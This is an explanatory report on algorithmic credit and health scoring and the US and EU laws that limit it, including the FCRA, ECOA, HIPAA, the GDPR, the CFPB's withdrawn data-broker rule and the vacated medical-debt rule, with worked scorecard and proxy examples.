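# Regulating health and financial data to limit harmful algorithmic scoring: what extensions of existing law could and could not achieve

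## How scores are made and where existing law applies

A score is a number or grade that is computed from data about a person and predicts something about them, such as whether they will repay a loan, what their medical care will cost next year or how long they will need a nursing home. Lenders, insurers, hospitals, employers, phone companies and public agencies use scores to decide whom to accept, what to charge and whom to check more closely. The best-known example is the US credit score. Fair, Isaac & Co., now FICO, devised a three-digit version in 1956 (Citron and Pasquale 2014, *The Scored Society*), and FICO scores now run from 300 to 850.

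Few legislators had modern scoring in mind when they wrote the laws that now apply to it. They wanted accurate credit files, equal treatment for women seeking loans, or confidential medical records. How much these laws can limit harmful scoring depends largely on which steps in making a score they regulate.

### From past records to a decision

A hypothetical lender wants to score applicants for a $5,000 loan. It starts with records of 10,000 loans it made some years ago, including what it knew about each borrower on the day of application. It then picks a target, the outcome the model will predict. Here the target is default, defined for simplicity as a payment more than 90 days late within two years, and 600 of the borrowers defaulted. The lender could also have chosen "ever late" or "profit earned from the customer", and each choice would rank the same people differently. The records cover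 only people the lender accepted, so nobody knows how the refused applicants would have paid.

The next step is to set the inputs, which are the characteristics the model uses, and their weights. Of the 10,000 borrowers, 7,000 had no late payment on file in the two years before they applied, and 210 of them defaulted, or about 32 repaid loans for each default. Another 2,000 had one late payment, and 200 of them defaulted, a ratio of 9 to 1. The remaining 1,000 had two or more late payments, and 190 of them defaulted, a ratio of a little over 4 to 1. Many scoring models use a scale on which a fixed number of points, say 20, doubles the odds of repayment. Going from 9 to 1 to 32 to 1 takes slightly less than two doublings, so a clean record is worth about 37 points more than a single late payment. If a clean record earns 60 points and the lender rounds to the nearest five, one late payment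 earns 25 and two or more earn nothing.

A model that adds up points for each characteristic in this way is a scorecard. In practice a statistician fits all the characteristics together, so that two inputs carrying the same information do not count twice. The lender's finished scorecard might look like this:

| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Late payments, past two years | none: 60; one: 25; two or more: 0 |
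| Share of credit limit in use | under 30%: 45; 30–70%: 30; over 70%: 5 |
| Age of oldest account | over 8 years: 30; 2–8 years: 20; under 2 years: 5 |
| Applications for credit, past six months | none or one: 20; two or more: 5 |

The cut-off is a business choice. If the lender earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $3,000 on a default, it breaks even at ten repaid loans per default, which in this example corresponds to a cut-off of 90 points. An applicant with one late payment, cards used to 80% of their limit, a five-year-old account and no recent applications gets 25 + 5 + 20 + 20 = 70. Scoring 20 points below the cut-off halves the odds to about five repaid loans per default, a 17% risk of default, so the lender refuses her.

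Newer models replace the short table with hundreds or thousands of inputs but follow the same steps. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Hiller and Jones, 2022) describes lenders that use SAT scores, location data and the time of day someone applies, on the theory that late-night applications are riskier. Lenders have a legitimate reason to look beyond credit histories. A 2015 count by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator that writes most credit rules, found that about 26 million Americans had no credit history and another 19 million had too little for a score.

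### What "harmful" covers

The refused applicant could have several complaints. One is that the data is wrong. The late payment might belong to somebody else with a similar name, and without it she has 105 points and gets the loan. Errors or gaps in files seem to be common. Citron and Pasquale cite a study of 500,000 files in which 29% of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at the three big US credit bureaus. They also note that 70% of this spread remained after the bureaus adopted a newer model, VantageScore. Since all three bureaus used that model, differences between their files seem to be a bigger cause than differences between their formulas, though Citron and Pasquale read the spread as a sign that the scores are arbitrary.

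The score might instead rest on correct data but predict the wrong thing, as when a hospital's risk score predicts the cost of care and its users take it for a measure of illness. A score can also produce unequal results. Citron and Pasquale give the example of a model that gives lower scores for migratory work or low-paid service jobs. If most people in those jobs belong to racial minorities, the minorities get fewer loans, even if nobody intends to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact, meaning that a rule that is neutral on its face produces unequal results for a protected group. Payment records can also carry past discrimination into new scores, since people who have paid too much for credit because of discrimination are more likely to have paid late.

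A person may also have no way to contest the result, because the bureau keeps the formula secret and she cannot tell which fact counted against her. The company scoring her may use her data in ways she never expected. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued the card company CompuCredit over an undisclosed scoring model. According to the FTC, the company cut people's credit partly because they had used their cards to pay for things like personal counselling. Hiller and Jones point out that insurers also use credit scores to set rates and that employers consult them.

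These harms can reinforce each other. A low score makes the next loan more expensive, which makes default more likely, and a default then appears to confirm the score.

### Four laws and whom they bind

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 regulates consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people for lenders, insurers, employers and landlords. It also places some duties on those who supply and use the files. Congress was concerned that growing databases could harm people without their knowledge. The Act's purpose clause, reproduced in EPIC's *The Fair Credit Reporting Act*, calls for procedures that are fair to the consumer with regard to "confidentiality, accuracy, relevancy, and proper utilization". People may inspect their files, dispute errors and add a note if a dispute is not resolved.

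The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 applies to creditors in both consumer and business lending. It originally prohibited discrimination by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. The act does not list health as a protected characteristic. The CFPB implements the act through Regulation B.

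HIPAA, the 1996 US health privacy law, is narrower than many people assume. Its privacy rule binds health insurers, clearinghouses that process medical claims, and care providers who bill electronically. *Who must comply with HIPAA privacy standards?*, guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services, states that the department has no authority over other types of private business. The aim was to protect identifiable health information from misuse, though the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* describes privacy as to some extent a secondary priority, serving wider health reform.

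HIPAA leaves the organizations it covers a good deal of room for scoring. An insurer or hospital may use patient records for "health care operations" without asking the patient. eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* includes in this category underwriting, setting premiums, managing costs, coordinating care and work to reduce health care costs across a population. A separate provision keeps genetic information out of most underwriting. Contractors who do data analysis or actuarial work for an insurer may also handle the records, under HIPAA's restrictions. The definitions in § 164.501 also let a provider collecting a bill send a credit bureau the patient's name, address, date of birth, social security number, account number and payment history, plus the provider's own name and address. The list doesn't include the diagnosis, but the provider's name can reveal much of it if, for example, the provider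 is a cancer clinic.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers personal data in nearly every sector. It binds organisations that decide how to process such data, and their contractors, if they are established in the EU, offer goods or services to people there, or monitor people's behaviour there. Its purpose is to protect people when others process their data while letting data move freely within the EU. An organisation needs a legal ground for each use of personal data, and a stronger one for health data.

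### Four kinds of rule

Most of the legal limits on scoring, in these statutes and elsewhere, belong to one of four kinds.

An input rule forbids or limits the use of certain data in a score, and it applies before anyone computes the weights. Regulation B contains a strict input rule. Under the regulation's official commentary, as amended by the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), age is the only characteristic on ECOA's list of prohibited bases that a scoring model may include as a variable, and only if the model is statistically sound and does not count old age against the applicant.

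An explanation duty requires someone to tell the scored person, after the decision, why the result came out as it did. In the US this is usually done through an adverse action notice, which a lender or other user must send after refusing someone or giving worse terms. In credit cases the notice must include the main reasons, which are easy to calculate from a scorecard. The refused applicant lost 40 points against the maximum on credit use, 35 on late payments and 10 on the age of her account, so the notice would list credit use first. This is useful to her, because she would have reached 95 and got the loan if she had been using half her limit. But the notice need not contain the points. Citron and Pasquale complain that people learn very little from phrases such as "type of bank accounts", and that a borrower still cannot work out how paying off a debt would change her score. When a score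 depends on thousands of interacting inputs, even finding the main reasons becomes a technical problem.

A human review duty applies between the score and the outcome, requiring a person to make or recheck the decision. The leading example is Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A reviewer reading an applicant's file might spot a late payment that belongs to someone else, but would be unlikely to notice that the score penalizes late payments too heavily, because that shows up only across many files.

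A testing duty requires the maker or user of a score to examine it for errors or unequal results. It covers the whole model, before and during use. Regulation B imposes a modest version on lenders whose models count age. They must revalidate those models often enough to keep them statistically sound, for instance by checking the delinquency rate in each score interval. This kind of test checks only whether the score still predicts its target, so a model could pass even if it predicted the wrong target well or refused far more women than men. The tester can detect unequal results only by comparing groups, which takes data or estimates about who belongs to which group. Finding a bad target means comparing the score with what its users really want to know.

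### What a ban on one input leaves behind

Input rules are the most direct of the four, but proxies are a well-known weakness. A proxy is a permitted piece of data that carries much of the same information as a forbidden one. One can calculate how much of a ban's effect remains when a proxy is available.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender for loans. Of these, 200 are chronically ill and 10% of them default, while 5% of the other 800 default. The law forbids the lender to use illness, but the lender has a flag for high pharmacy spending, which marks 80% of the ill applicants and 10% of the others. Assume the flag is linked to default only through illness.

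| | Ill | Not ill | Expected defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 160 | 80 | 16 + 4 = 20 | 8.3% |
| No flag | 40 | 720 | 4 + 36 = 40 | 5.3% |

The lender now predicts 8.3% for everyone with the flag and 5.3% for everyone without it. The average prediction is about 7.7% for people who are ill (0.8 × 8.3% + 0.2 × 5.3%) and about 5.6% for everyone else (0.1 × 8.3% + 0.9 × 5.3%). The ban has reduced the gap between the groups by 57%, from 5 percentage points to a little over 2.

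The surviving share, 43%, is the square of the correlation between the flag and illness (about 0.66 here), so it rises quickly as the proxy improves. A flag that marked 95% of the ill and 2% of the others would preserve about 85% of the gap. A single shopping habit is unlikely to be that accurate, but a model with a thousand inputs can combine many weak proxies into a strong one even if nobody was looking for one.

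Cut-offs make the result harsher for individuals. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 8%. Before the ban, it refused all 200 ill applicants and nobody else. After the ban, it refuses the 240 applicants with the pharmacy flag, of whom 160 are ill and 80 are healthy. The other 40 ill applicants now get loans. The legislator could ban the pharmacy flag as well, but late payments also correlate with illness, and a lender barred from using them has little left to score with.

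In the US, Regulation B used to warn lenders that neutral factors in a credit score could be challenged under an "effects test", the rule's name for disparate impact. The CFPB deleted the test in a rule of 22 April 2026, with an effective date of 21 July. Under the new rule, a neutral criterion that works as a proxy breaches the regulation only if the lender designed or applied it with the intention of favouring or disfavouring a protected group. If the example concerned national origin instead of illness, and the lender used a habit common among immigrants instead of the pharmacy flag, choosing that habit purely because it predicts default would not breach Regulation B, however large the remaining gap.

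The dispute is over how to read the 1970s statute. The CFPB argues that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits but lacks the kind of wording about effects that the Supreme Court relied on when it allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. It also worries that fear of liability pushes lenders to consider race or sex when they design their policies. Opponents, who sent most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal, cite among other things the 1976 Senate report, which left courts and agencies free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. They also argue that complex models make an effects test more necessary. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for ECOA. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the change (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued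 Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, an announcement for one of the groups representing them). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

### An early proposal for due process

Before most of these fights, Citron and Pasquale called for extending due process, the fair procedure that Americans can demand from their government, to private scores. They argued that a score can shut someone out of credit, work or housing much as an official decision can, so the people who run it should owe similar explanations. They did not claim that the Constitution already required this, since FICO and the credit bureaus are not government bodies.

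They proposed different rights at different steps. When a firm calculates a score, its method should normally be open to inspection, with closed expert review where a trade secret deserves protection. When the score is passed to someone else, the person scored should be told. When employers, insurers or health care companies use the score, the system should need a licence and regular audits, and the licensing body could bar the use of especially sensitive data, such as the lists of rape victims and AIDS patients that data brokers have sold. They also wanted people to be able to see how changes to their record would affect their score, much as Canada lets would-be immigrants test their points online.

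The standard objection to publishing a scoring formula is that people will game it. Citron and Pasquale partly agree, noting that if everyone learned that four credit accounts was the ideal number, desperate borrowers would arrange to have four. But they argue that most signals of good credit are hard to fake, and that the real commercial advantage probably lies in holding a lot of data. Their point about faking seems right for payment history but less convincing for an input such as the hour of application, which anyone can easily change.

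Much of the plan needed new legislation, which its proponents did not expect Congress to pass soon. They thought the FTC could first use its existing power over unfair business practices, starting with credit scores. For data gathering, they wanted to extend the FCRA to any firm holding data on more than 2,000 people, whatever the firm used the data for.

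## US credit reporting law and the abandoned rule on data brokers

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) comes closer than any other US statute to a general law on scores. It applies to credit, insurance, jobs and housing, but only when the information is a "consumer report" supplied by a "consumer reporting agency". In 2023 the CFPB set out to interpret those terms broadly enough to cover most data brokers, which collect and sell data about people they have no direct dealings with, but it abandoned the effort in 2025.

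### What counts as a consumer report

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer report is information that a consumer reporting agency communicates, in any form, about a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal traits or way of life. Someone must also use the information, expect to use it, or have collected it, at least in part, to help decide whether the person is eligible for personal credit or insurance, a job, or another purpose the Act lists.

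A consumer reporting agency is anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers in order to furnish consumer reports to third parties. It must do so for money or as a nonprofit cooperative, and must use interstate commerce. The definitions of "consumer reporting agency" and "consumer report" refer to each other, so a company can dispute coverage by contesting either one. The list of characteristics a consumer report can cover is so broad that it excludes very little, and most arguments are about the purpose of the information.

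Applied to three kinds of score, the definitions give these results:

| | Credit bureau's score | Lender's in-house score | Broker's marketing list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the maker pass it to others? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it bear on credit, character or way of life? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it help decide eligibility? | Yes | Yes | The broker says no |
| Does the maker assemble data to supply reports? | Yes | No | The broker says no |
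| Is it a consumer report? | Yes | No | Usually not |

The in-house score falls outside the Act because the lender calculates it for itself. If the model uses a credit bureau's file, that file is still a consumer report, and the lender has duties as a user of that report. If the model uses only the application form and the lender's own account records, the FCRA adds almost nothing, although ECOA still applies.

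Marketing lists are a harder case. Brokers sort people into groups with names such as "Financially Challenged" and "Modest Wages", and they also sell lists of people with clinical depression, according to the CFPB's *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2024). Much of this information is similar to what credit bureaus hold, but its expected use is different. Kraczon and Sherman (2025), in *Unbridled and Underregulated*, a paper for the privacy group EPIC, give the example of a mobile app that sells its users' data. The FCRA may not apply if the app expects the buyer only to target advertisements, but it does apply if the app expects the buyer to consider the same data in a credit decision.

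Congress also excluded from the definition of a consumer report any report that contains only the reporting company's own dealings with the person, so a shop can tell a lender how a customer pays without sending a consumer report. Companies with a common owner may share such records too, and may share other information once the customer has had a chance to opt out. Medical information is an exception, so a bank could not rely on these exclusions to give a sister company a list of customers based on their payments for medical products.

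### What the law requires of agencies and users

An agency's strictest duty is to supply a report only for a permitted purpose, such as a credit application, an insurance policy, a job, a court order or the written instructions of the person concerned. Marketing is generally not permitted, although lenders and insurers may use reports to select people for firm offers. Congress had seen how loosely the industry worked before 1970. A reporter who invented a company and pretended to offer credit got 10 of the 20 reports requested.

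Agencies must also follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy", show people what is in their files, and correct information found to be wrong. Later amendments imposed duties on those who supply data to agencies.

People can use these rights only if they know that a report has hurt them. A lender, landlord, employer or insurer who refuses someone because of a consumer report must send them an adverse action notice. The notice names the agency that supplied the report, explains the right to dispute errors and offers a free copy of the report if the person asks within 60 days, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022*. If the decision relied on a credit score, the notice must also give the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them.

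These rules would help the hypothetical loan applicant if the late payment in her file was a stranger's. The notice would lead her to the credit bureau, she would see the payment in her file, and a successful dispute would get her the loan. If the payment was hers but the scorecard penalized it too heavily, neither the notice nor the file would reveal the problem. These rules do not require the bureau or the lender to test whether the score treats late payments, or groups of people, sensibly.

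### Choosing the reasons for a refusal

ECOA separately requires lenders to give the main reasons for their decision, which can differ from the key factors behind a credit score. For example, a lender may have rejected someone with a mediocre score because of low income. Under the CFPB's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, listing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA, but a lender can put both explanations on one form.

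The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick reasons from a scorecard. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each characteristic with the average among people who passed narrowly, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose the averages for the earlier scorecard are as follows:

| Characteristic | Her points | Average, narrow passes | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
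|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 25 | 42 | 17 | 46 | 21 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 5 | 19 | 14 | 32 | 27 |
| Age of oldest account | 20 | 14 | none | 20 | none |
| Recent applications | 20 | 17 | none | 16 | none |
| Total | 70 | 92 | | 114 | |

She lost the most points on late payments when compared with people who barely passed, and on credit use when compared with everyone. Both comparisons give the same two reasons, so the choice between them matters little here. Counting down from the maximum would add a third reason, the age of her oldest account, where she is 10 points short of the top score but no worse than average.

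The lender must give the actual reasons, even if they look odd, but it need not explain them. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The commentary does not set a number of reasons, though it suggests that more than four are unlikely to help.

Both comparisons assume that each characteristic has its own points, but in many machine-learning models the effect of one input depends on others. For example, a model might predict a 4% risk of default for an applicant with a clean record. A late payment adds 4 percentage points. A recent job change and an application made at night add nothing separately but 6 percentage points together. The lender refuses anyone above 9%, so it refuses an applicant with all three, whose predicted risk is 14%.

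A lender could rank the facts by deleting one at a time and seeing how far the risk falls. Deleting either the job change or the hour of application lowers it by 6 points, and deleting the late payment lowers it by 4, so the late payment ranks last. If the lender instead adds each fact alone to a clean record, the late payment raises the risk by 4 points and the other two don't change it, so the late payment ranks first. Shapley values, a common technique, average each fact's effect over every order in which the facts could be added. They give 4 points to the late payment and 3 to each of the others.

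Each answer is mathematically correct, and two lenders using the same model could send the same person different reasons. But the answers are not equally useful to her. Without the late payment, her risk would be 10% and she would still be refused, whereas applying at noon would have lowered it to 8% and got her the loan. Only the deletion method identifies the hour of application. With a thousand overlapping inputs, the differences are likely to be greater, since a model can spread the weight of one underlying fact over dozens of them.

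When the Senate extended ECOA in 1976, it wanted these notices to reduce discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to help rejected applicants learn where their credit was weak. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, reproduces the Senate's explanation. Choosing the reasons given in a notice arbitrarily undermines both aims, though probably the educational one more.

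### Guidance on complex algorithms, and its withdrawal

The CFPB at first stressed lenders' flexibility. According to the same Federal Reserve article, the agency noted in a blog post that Regulation B does not prescribe a particular list of reasons or require lenders to explain how a factor relates to credit risk.

The CFPB's tone changed in May 2022, when it announced a circular on "black-box" models. Lenders had to give specific and accurate reasons whatever technology they used, even if they did not understand their own model. A second circular, in September 2023, covered the checklist of common reasons on the CFPB's sample forms. A lender could not tick the nearest box if the real reason was something else. If a model refused people because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not do. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped,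 "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would need to name the type of shop or goods. The circular cited the case against CompuCredit, which allegedly held spending at places such as pawn shops and night clubs against its customers.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, along with others on hiring scores, the permitted purposes for credit reports and the investigation of disputes. It called the withdrawals "not necessarily final" but said it would not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

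The legal duty has changed much less, because the circulars interpreted existing rules without creating new obligations. The commentary in force since 21 July 2026 still requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually scored and forbids them to leave out a principal one. A lender that gives a vague reason therefore still risks a lawsuit, though it has lost a set of worked examples and has less reason to fear the CFPB.

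### The attempt to cover data brokers

The CFPB began with a request for information in March 2023, which drew more than 7,000 comments. On 15 September it published an outline of possible rules, including one that would treat many data brokers as consumer reporting agencies. It then consulted 16 small businesses, as the law requires before such a rule. It moved the medical debt proposals into a separate rule, which it finalized in January 2025 and a court has since struck down.

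The formal proposal on data brokers, issued in December 2024, would have applied the Act to them in two main ways. First, a broker that sold information about someone's credit history, credit score, debt payments, or income or financial tier would generally be a consumer reporting agency, whatever the buyer wanted the information for. Second, any information from a consumer reporting agency would be a consumer report if a buyer used it to make decisions about credit, insurance or employment, or for another purpose in the Act, even if the agency did not know the buyer's plans.

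A "Financially Challenged" list would thus have become a consumer report, and brokers could no longer have sold it to advertisers. A list of people with depression would not have been covered automatically, because the four types of data were all financial, although the CFPB had included health data among its reasons for acting. Such a list would have become a consumer report only if somebody used, expected to use or had collected the information for an eligibility decision.

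The proposal also dealt with workarounds. Credit bureaus sell "credit header" data, such as names, addresses and social security numbers, to buyers who could not lawfully get the full report. The CFPB wanted to treat identifiers collected for consumer reports as consumer reports. It offered three options for limiting the sale of supposedly anonymous data. The rule would have stopped agencies from using their own data to run campaigns for advertisers while claiming that they had not handed over any reports. It would also have required a person's consent to be on a separate form that stated the purpose.

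Supporters argued that brokers sell much the same data as credit bureaus and cause the same harms without the same duties. Rohit Chopra, then the director of the CFPB, said brokers could profit from enabling scams, stalking and spying. EPIC's *CFPB Fair Credit Reporting Act Rulemaking* adds that data used in decisions on credit, jobs or housing can worsen existing inequalities, and that people can't stop the collection or even see it. Kraczon and Sherman point out that every general state privacy law exempts data that the FCRA covers, which gives brokers an incentive to invoke the Act to avoid state laws and deny that it applies when it would restrict them. This is a good argument for a clear boundary on what the FCRA covers. However, more FCRA coverage would also have taken more data out of the state laws unless the states removed their exemptions, as Kraczon and Sherman recommend.

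Industry objected to the proposal's breadth and legal basis. An analysis of the 2023 outline on JD Supra, a website for law firms' client notes, warned that it could turn software companies, online marketers and lead generators into consumer reporting agencies. A broker would be liable for a customer's later use of the data, whatever the broker intended. The analysis also called it odd to protect names and addresses that other financial privacy law leaves unprotected when they are already public. The Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), which represents credit bureaus, said the proposal did not fit the plain text of the Act, and repeated this when it welcomed the withdrawal (CDIA, 2025).

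The statute's text offers support to both sides. The definition of a consumer report includes information that somebody "used" for an eligibility decision, which supports the CFPB's view that the seller's ignorance does not matter. But a company is an agency only if it assembles data *for the purpose of* furnishing consumer reports, and a broker that sells only to advertisers can plausibly deny having that purpose. The automatic rule for financial data seems the most vulnerable part of the proposal, because it assumed that sellers of income or credit data must always expect the data to be used for eligibility decisions, even when the buyer is a furniture chain planning a mailing.

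The CFPB, under acting director Russell Vought, withdrew the proposed rule on 15 May 2025, so no court ruled on it. *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V); Withdrawal* (2025) gives as reasons a change in policy, the bureau's ongoing revision of how it interprets the Act, and commenters' doubts about its authority. Any future attempt will need a new proposal and a new round of comments.

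Even a final rule would have missed a good deal of scoring. The statute excludes a company's own dealings with its customers, and the CFPB could not remove that exclusion, so the rule would not have covered scores that a bank or insurer builds in-house from such records. It also would not have covered uses that the Act does not list, unless the data was financial or came from a credit report. An online shop that scored visitors by their browsing to decide who saw a discount would have had no new duties. The rule might have favoured large companies, which hold more data of their own and need brokers less. The brokers it did cover would have taken on duties about access, accuracy and permitted purposes, but no duty to test their scores.

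### How well the existing duties work

Extending the FCRA would achieve less if its present duties work badly, and some evidence suggests they do. In 2003 Congress ordered the FTC to study the accuracy of credit files. In its main study, reported in December 2012, 1,001 people checked their files with help from researchers. About a quarter found an error that might matter, and about a fifth got a credit bureau to change their file after a dispute. For about 5%, the errors were serious enough to put them in a worse risk class. The FTC later went back to 121 participants whose disputes had not fully succeeded, and about 70% still believed that at least one disputed item was wrong. Their belief doesn't prove an error, and the data is now old, but the studies are better evidence than complaint counts because the researchers did not rely on people coming forward.

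Complaint counts are large but hard to interpret. Credit and consumer reporting has been the largest category of complaints at the CFPB every year since 2017, and in 2023 it accounted for about 1.3 million complaints, or roughly 80% of the total. Complaints of all kinds then rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025 (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). The CFPB attributes much of this rise to social media influencers and to credit repair firms, which charge people to get bad marks removed from their files. That is plausible, since a firm can file the same complaint for thousands of clients, including clients whose late payments are real, and credit files are unlikely to have become twice as inaccurate in a year. But the surge doesn't explain most of the earlier complaints, and nobody has published a count of how many in any year were genuine.

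Enforcement has weakened at the same time. Americans for Financial Reform's *Statement for the Record* (2026), testimony from a coalition of consumer, labour and civil rights groups, lists several cases that the CFPB has dropped. In February 2025 the agency dismissed its suit against TransUnion, one of the three big credit bureaus, over designs that allegedly tricked people into subscriptions. It also ended early an order against U.S. Bank, which had opened accounts people had not asked for and obtained their credit reports without a permitted purpose to do so. The coalition acknowledges that the CFPB sued Experian, another of the three, in early 2025 over allegedly sham investigations of errors. If the allegation is right, the applicant with the stranger's late payment cannot rely on the investigation meant to correct it.

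### Proposals before Congress

In its statement for a House subcommittee hearing on 16 April 2026, the coalition opposed all four bills under discussion. H.R. 5775 would cap class action settlements under the FCRA at $500,000 and limit lawyers' fees. If the CFPB brings fewer cases, people with errors in their files depend more on private suits, so the cap would probably weaken the accuracy duty considerably. H.R. 8141 would shield resellers, companies that repackage the big bureaus' data for mortgage lenders and others, from some lawsuits over errors. H.R. 7588, a response to the suspected abuse of the complaint system, would require people to prove their identity, make them wait 60 days and stop the CFPB from publishing their descriptions of what happened. Identity checks would deter some mass filers, but withholding the descriptions would do little to stop them.

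The remaining bill, H.R. 5402, would change the inputs to credit scores by adding more rent and utility payments to credit files. It aims to help people who have no credit history. The coalition describes the reporting as mandatory and fears that one missed bill after a cold winter could stay on a poor household's credit record for years. The bill would probably help tenants who always pay on time to build a credit record, but leave those who sometimes pay late with a bad one.

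Instead of these bills, the coalition wants Congress to regulate credit bureaus like utilities, set up a public credit registry, and reintroduce the Comprehensive CREDIT Act. It also wants the CFPB to restart the data broker rule. The Comprehensive CREDIT Act, a 2020 bill, would reform the dispute process and restrict employers' use of credit data. It would also give the CFPB authority over the algorithms behind credit scores, which no rule about who counts as a consumer reporting agency could do.

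## Medical debt, Chile and the effects of deleting credit data

A law can limit scoring without regulating the model by removing one kind of data from the files the model uses. In the US, credit bureaus, a federal regulator and more than a dozen states have tried this with medical debt. Chile did it in 2012 with records of default, and some US states have barred employers from checking job applicants' credit reports. The effects depended largely on whether lenders or employers lost information they could not get elsewhere.

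### How a hospital bill reaches a credit score

A hospital or clinic typically spends 8 to 24 months trying to collect an unpaid bill from the patient, according to *The Effects of Medical Debt Relief* (Kluender, Mahoney and colleagues, 2024). It may then pass the bill to a debt collector or sell it at a steep discount. The collector can report it to the credit bureaus, which list it as a "collection". According to the CFPB's medical debt rule of January 2025, debt collectors supply nearly all the medical entries, which made up 57% of collections on credit reports in early 2022.

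The FCRA requires bureaus to replace the provider's name, address and telephone number in reports to lenders with codes that do not reveal who treated the patient or for what. The CFPB pointed out that a lender could still infer from the codes that the debt was related to health care.

Medical debt may be a poor predictor of whether someone will repay a loan. Patients often cannot choose when to get care and seldom know the price beforehand. In a 2022 survey, 43% of adults believed they had received a medical or dental bill with an error. Almost 6% of the medical collections in the CFPB's data were flagged as disputed, nearly three times the rate for credit cards. Some people told the agency that they had paid debts they did not think they owed to clear their credit reports. Collectors can therefore use credit reports to pressure people into paying, whether or not the bill is correct.

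### The bureaus' own deletions

Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three national credit bureaus, announced in March 2022 that they would report less medical debt. From July 2022 they deleted medical collections that people had paid and waited a year, instead of six months, before listing unpaid ones. By 11 April 2023 they had also deleted all medical collections with an initial balance below $500. Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports* that the share of consumers with a medical collection on file fell from 16% in 2019 to 4% in 2024. The CFPB's *Consumer Credit and the Removal of Medical Collections from Credit Reports* estimates that the 2023 deletion alone removed at least one medical collection for 22.8 million people and every medical collection for about 15.6 million.

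Credit-scoring companies were also changing their models. Older models had combined medical and other collections in a single total. FICO 9 and VantageScore 4.0, introduced between 2014 and 2017, gave medical collections less weight. In January 2023 VantageScore stopped counting them in its two latest versions. FICO still counts unpaid medical collections above $500, and FICO 8, its most widely used version in those years, treats a hospital bill in collections like any other collection debt.

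Urban Institute researchers estimated that about 27 million people's credit scores improved significantly during this period, according to *Medical Debt Is Disappearing From Americans' Credit Reports, Lifting Scores* (2023), a news story reposted by the insurance agency Word & Brown. Debt collectors and some doctors objected that patients would have less reason to pay, and warned that hospitals might demand money upfront. A California dermatologist sued the three credit bureaus on this ground in August 2023.

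### The CFPB's rule and the Texas judgment

The bureaus had left the larger debts on file and could reverse their voluntary policy at any time. In January 2025 the CFPB finalized a rule that would have stopped lenders from considering medical debt in credit decisions, with narrow exceptions, and generally stopped bureaus from including it in reports to lenders. According to Americans for Financial Reform, the rule was expected to remove $49 billion in debt from the reports of about 15 million people, raise scores by 20 points on average, and lead lenders to approve 22,000 more mortgages a year.

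Two trade associations, one for credit unions and one for credit bureaus, sued on 7 January 2025, the day the CFPB announced the rule. After the administration changed two weeks later, the agency joined the plaintiffs in asking the court to strike down its own rule. Two people with medical debt and two clinics intervened to defend it. On 11 July 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas vacated the whole rule before any of it had taken effect.

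The court's reasoning, set out in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), depends on three parts of the FCRA, which Congress wrote or rewrote in 2003:

- Bureaus may not give lenders medical information, unless it concerns only debts and they code it to hide the provider and the treatment.
- Lenders face a similar ban on seeking or using medical information, with an exception for information that bureaus handle as the Act's coding provision requires.
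- Regulators may permit lenders further uses of medical information if they find these necessary and appropriate.

Regulators had used the third part in 2005 to let lenders consider financial information about medical debts, provided they treated it no worse than comparable information and ignored the person's health. The CFPB argued in 2025 that its predecessors had never justified this exception, and that repealing it would make the general ban on medical information apply again in full.

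Judge Sean Jordan disagreed about the effect of repealing the 2005 exception. He read the second part of the statute as already letting lenders use debt information that a credit bureau has coded. The exception had gone further and allowed some information without codes. In his view, the CFPB could withdraw that extra permission but could not ban uses of medical information that Congress had allowed, because its power over exceptions only lets it add to them.

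The rule's defenders replied that Congress had added the words about coded information in the lenders' provision as a "technical and conforming amendment", and that the coding requirements only govern how to mask a debt once a regulator has permitted its disclosure. Jordan answered that technical amendments have the same legal force as any other law, and that the text does not require lenders or bureaus to wait for a regulator's permission. He added that Congress had shown it could ban medical debts from credit reports outright, by doing so for some veterans' debts.

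The rule would also have stopped bureaus from sending medical debts to lenders whose state forbids them to use such debts. The court rejected this part too, because Congress made loan applications one of the purposes for which a bureau may supply a report. A lender that must ignore one entry can still lawfully use the rest of the report.

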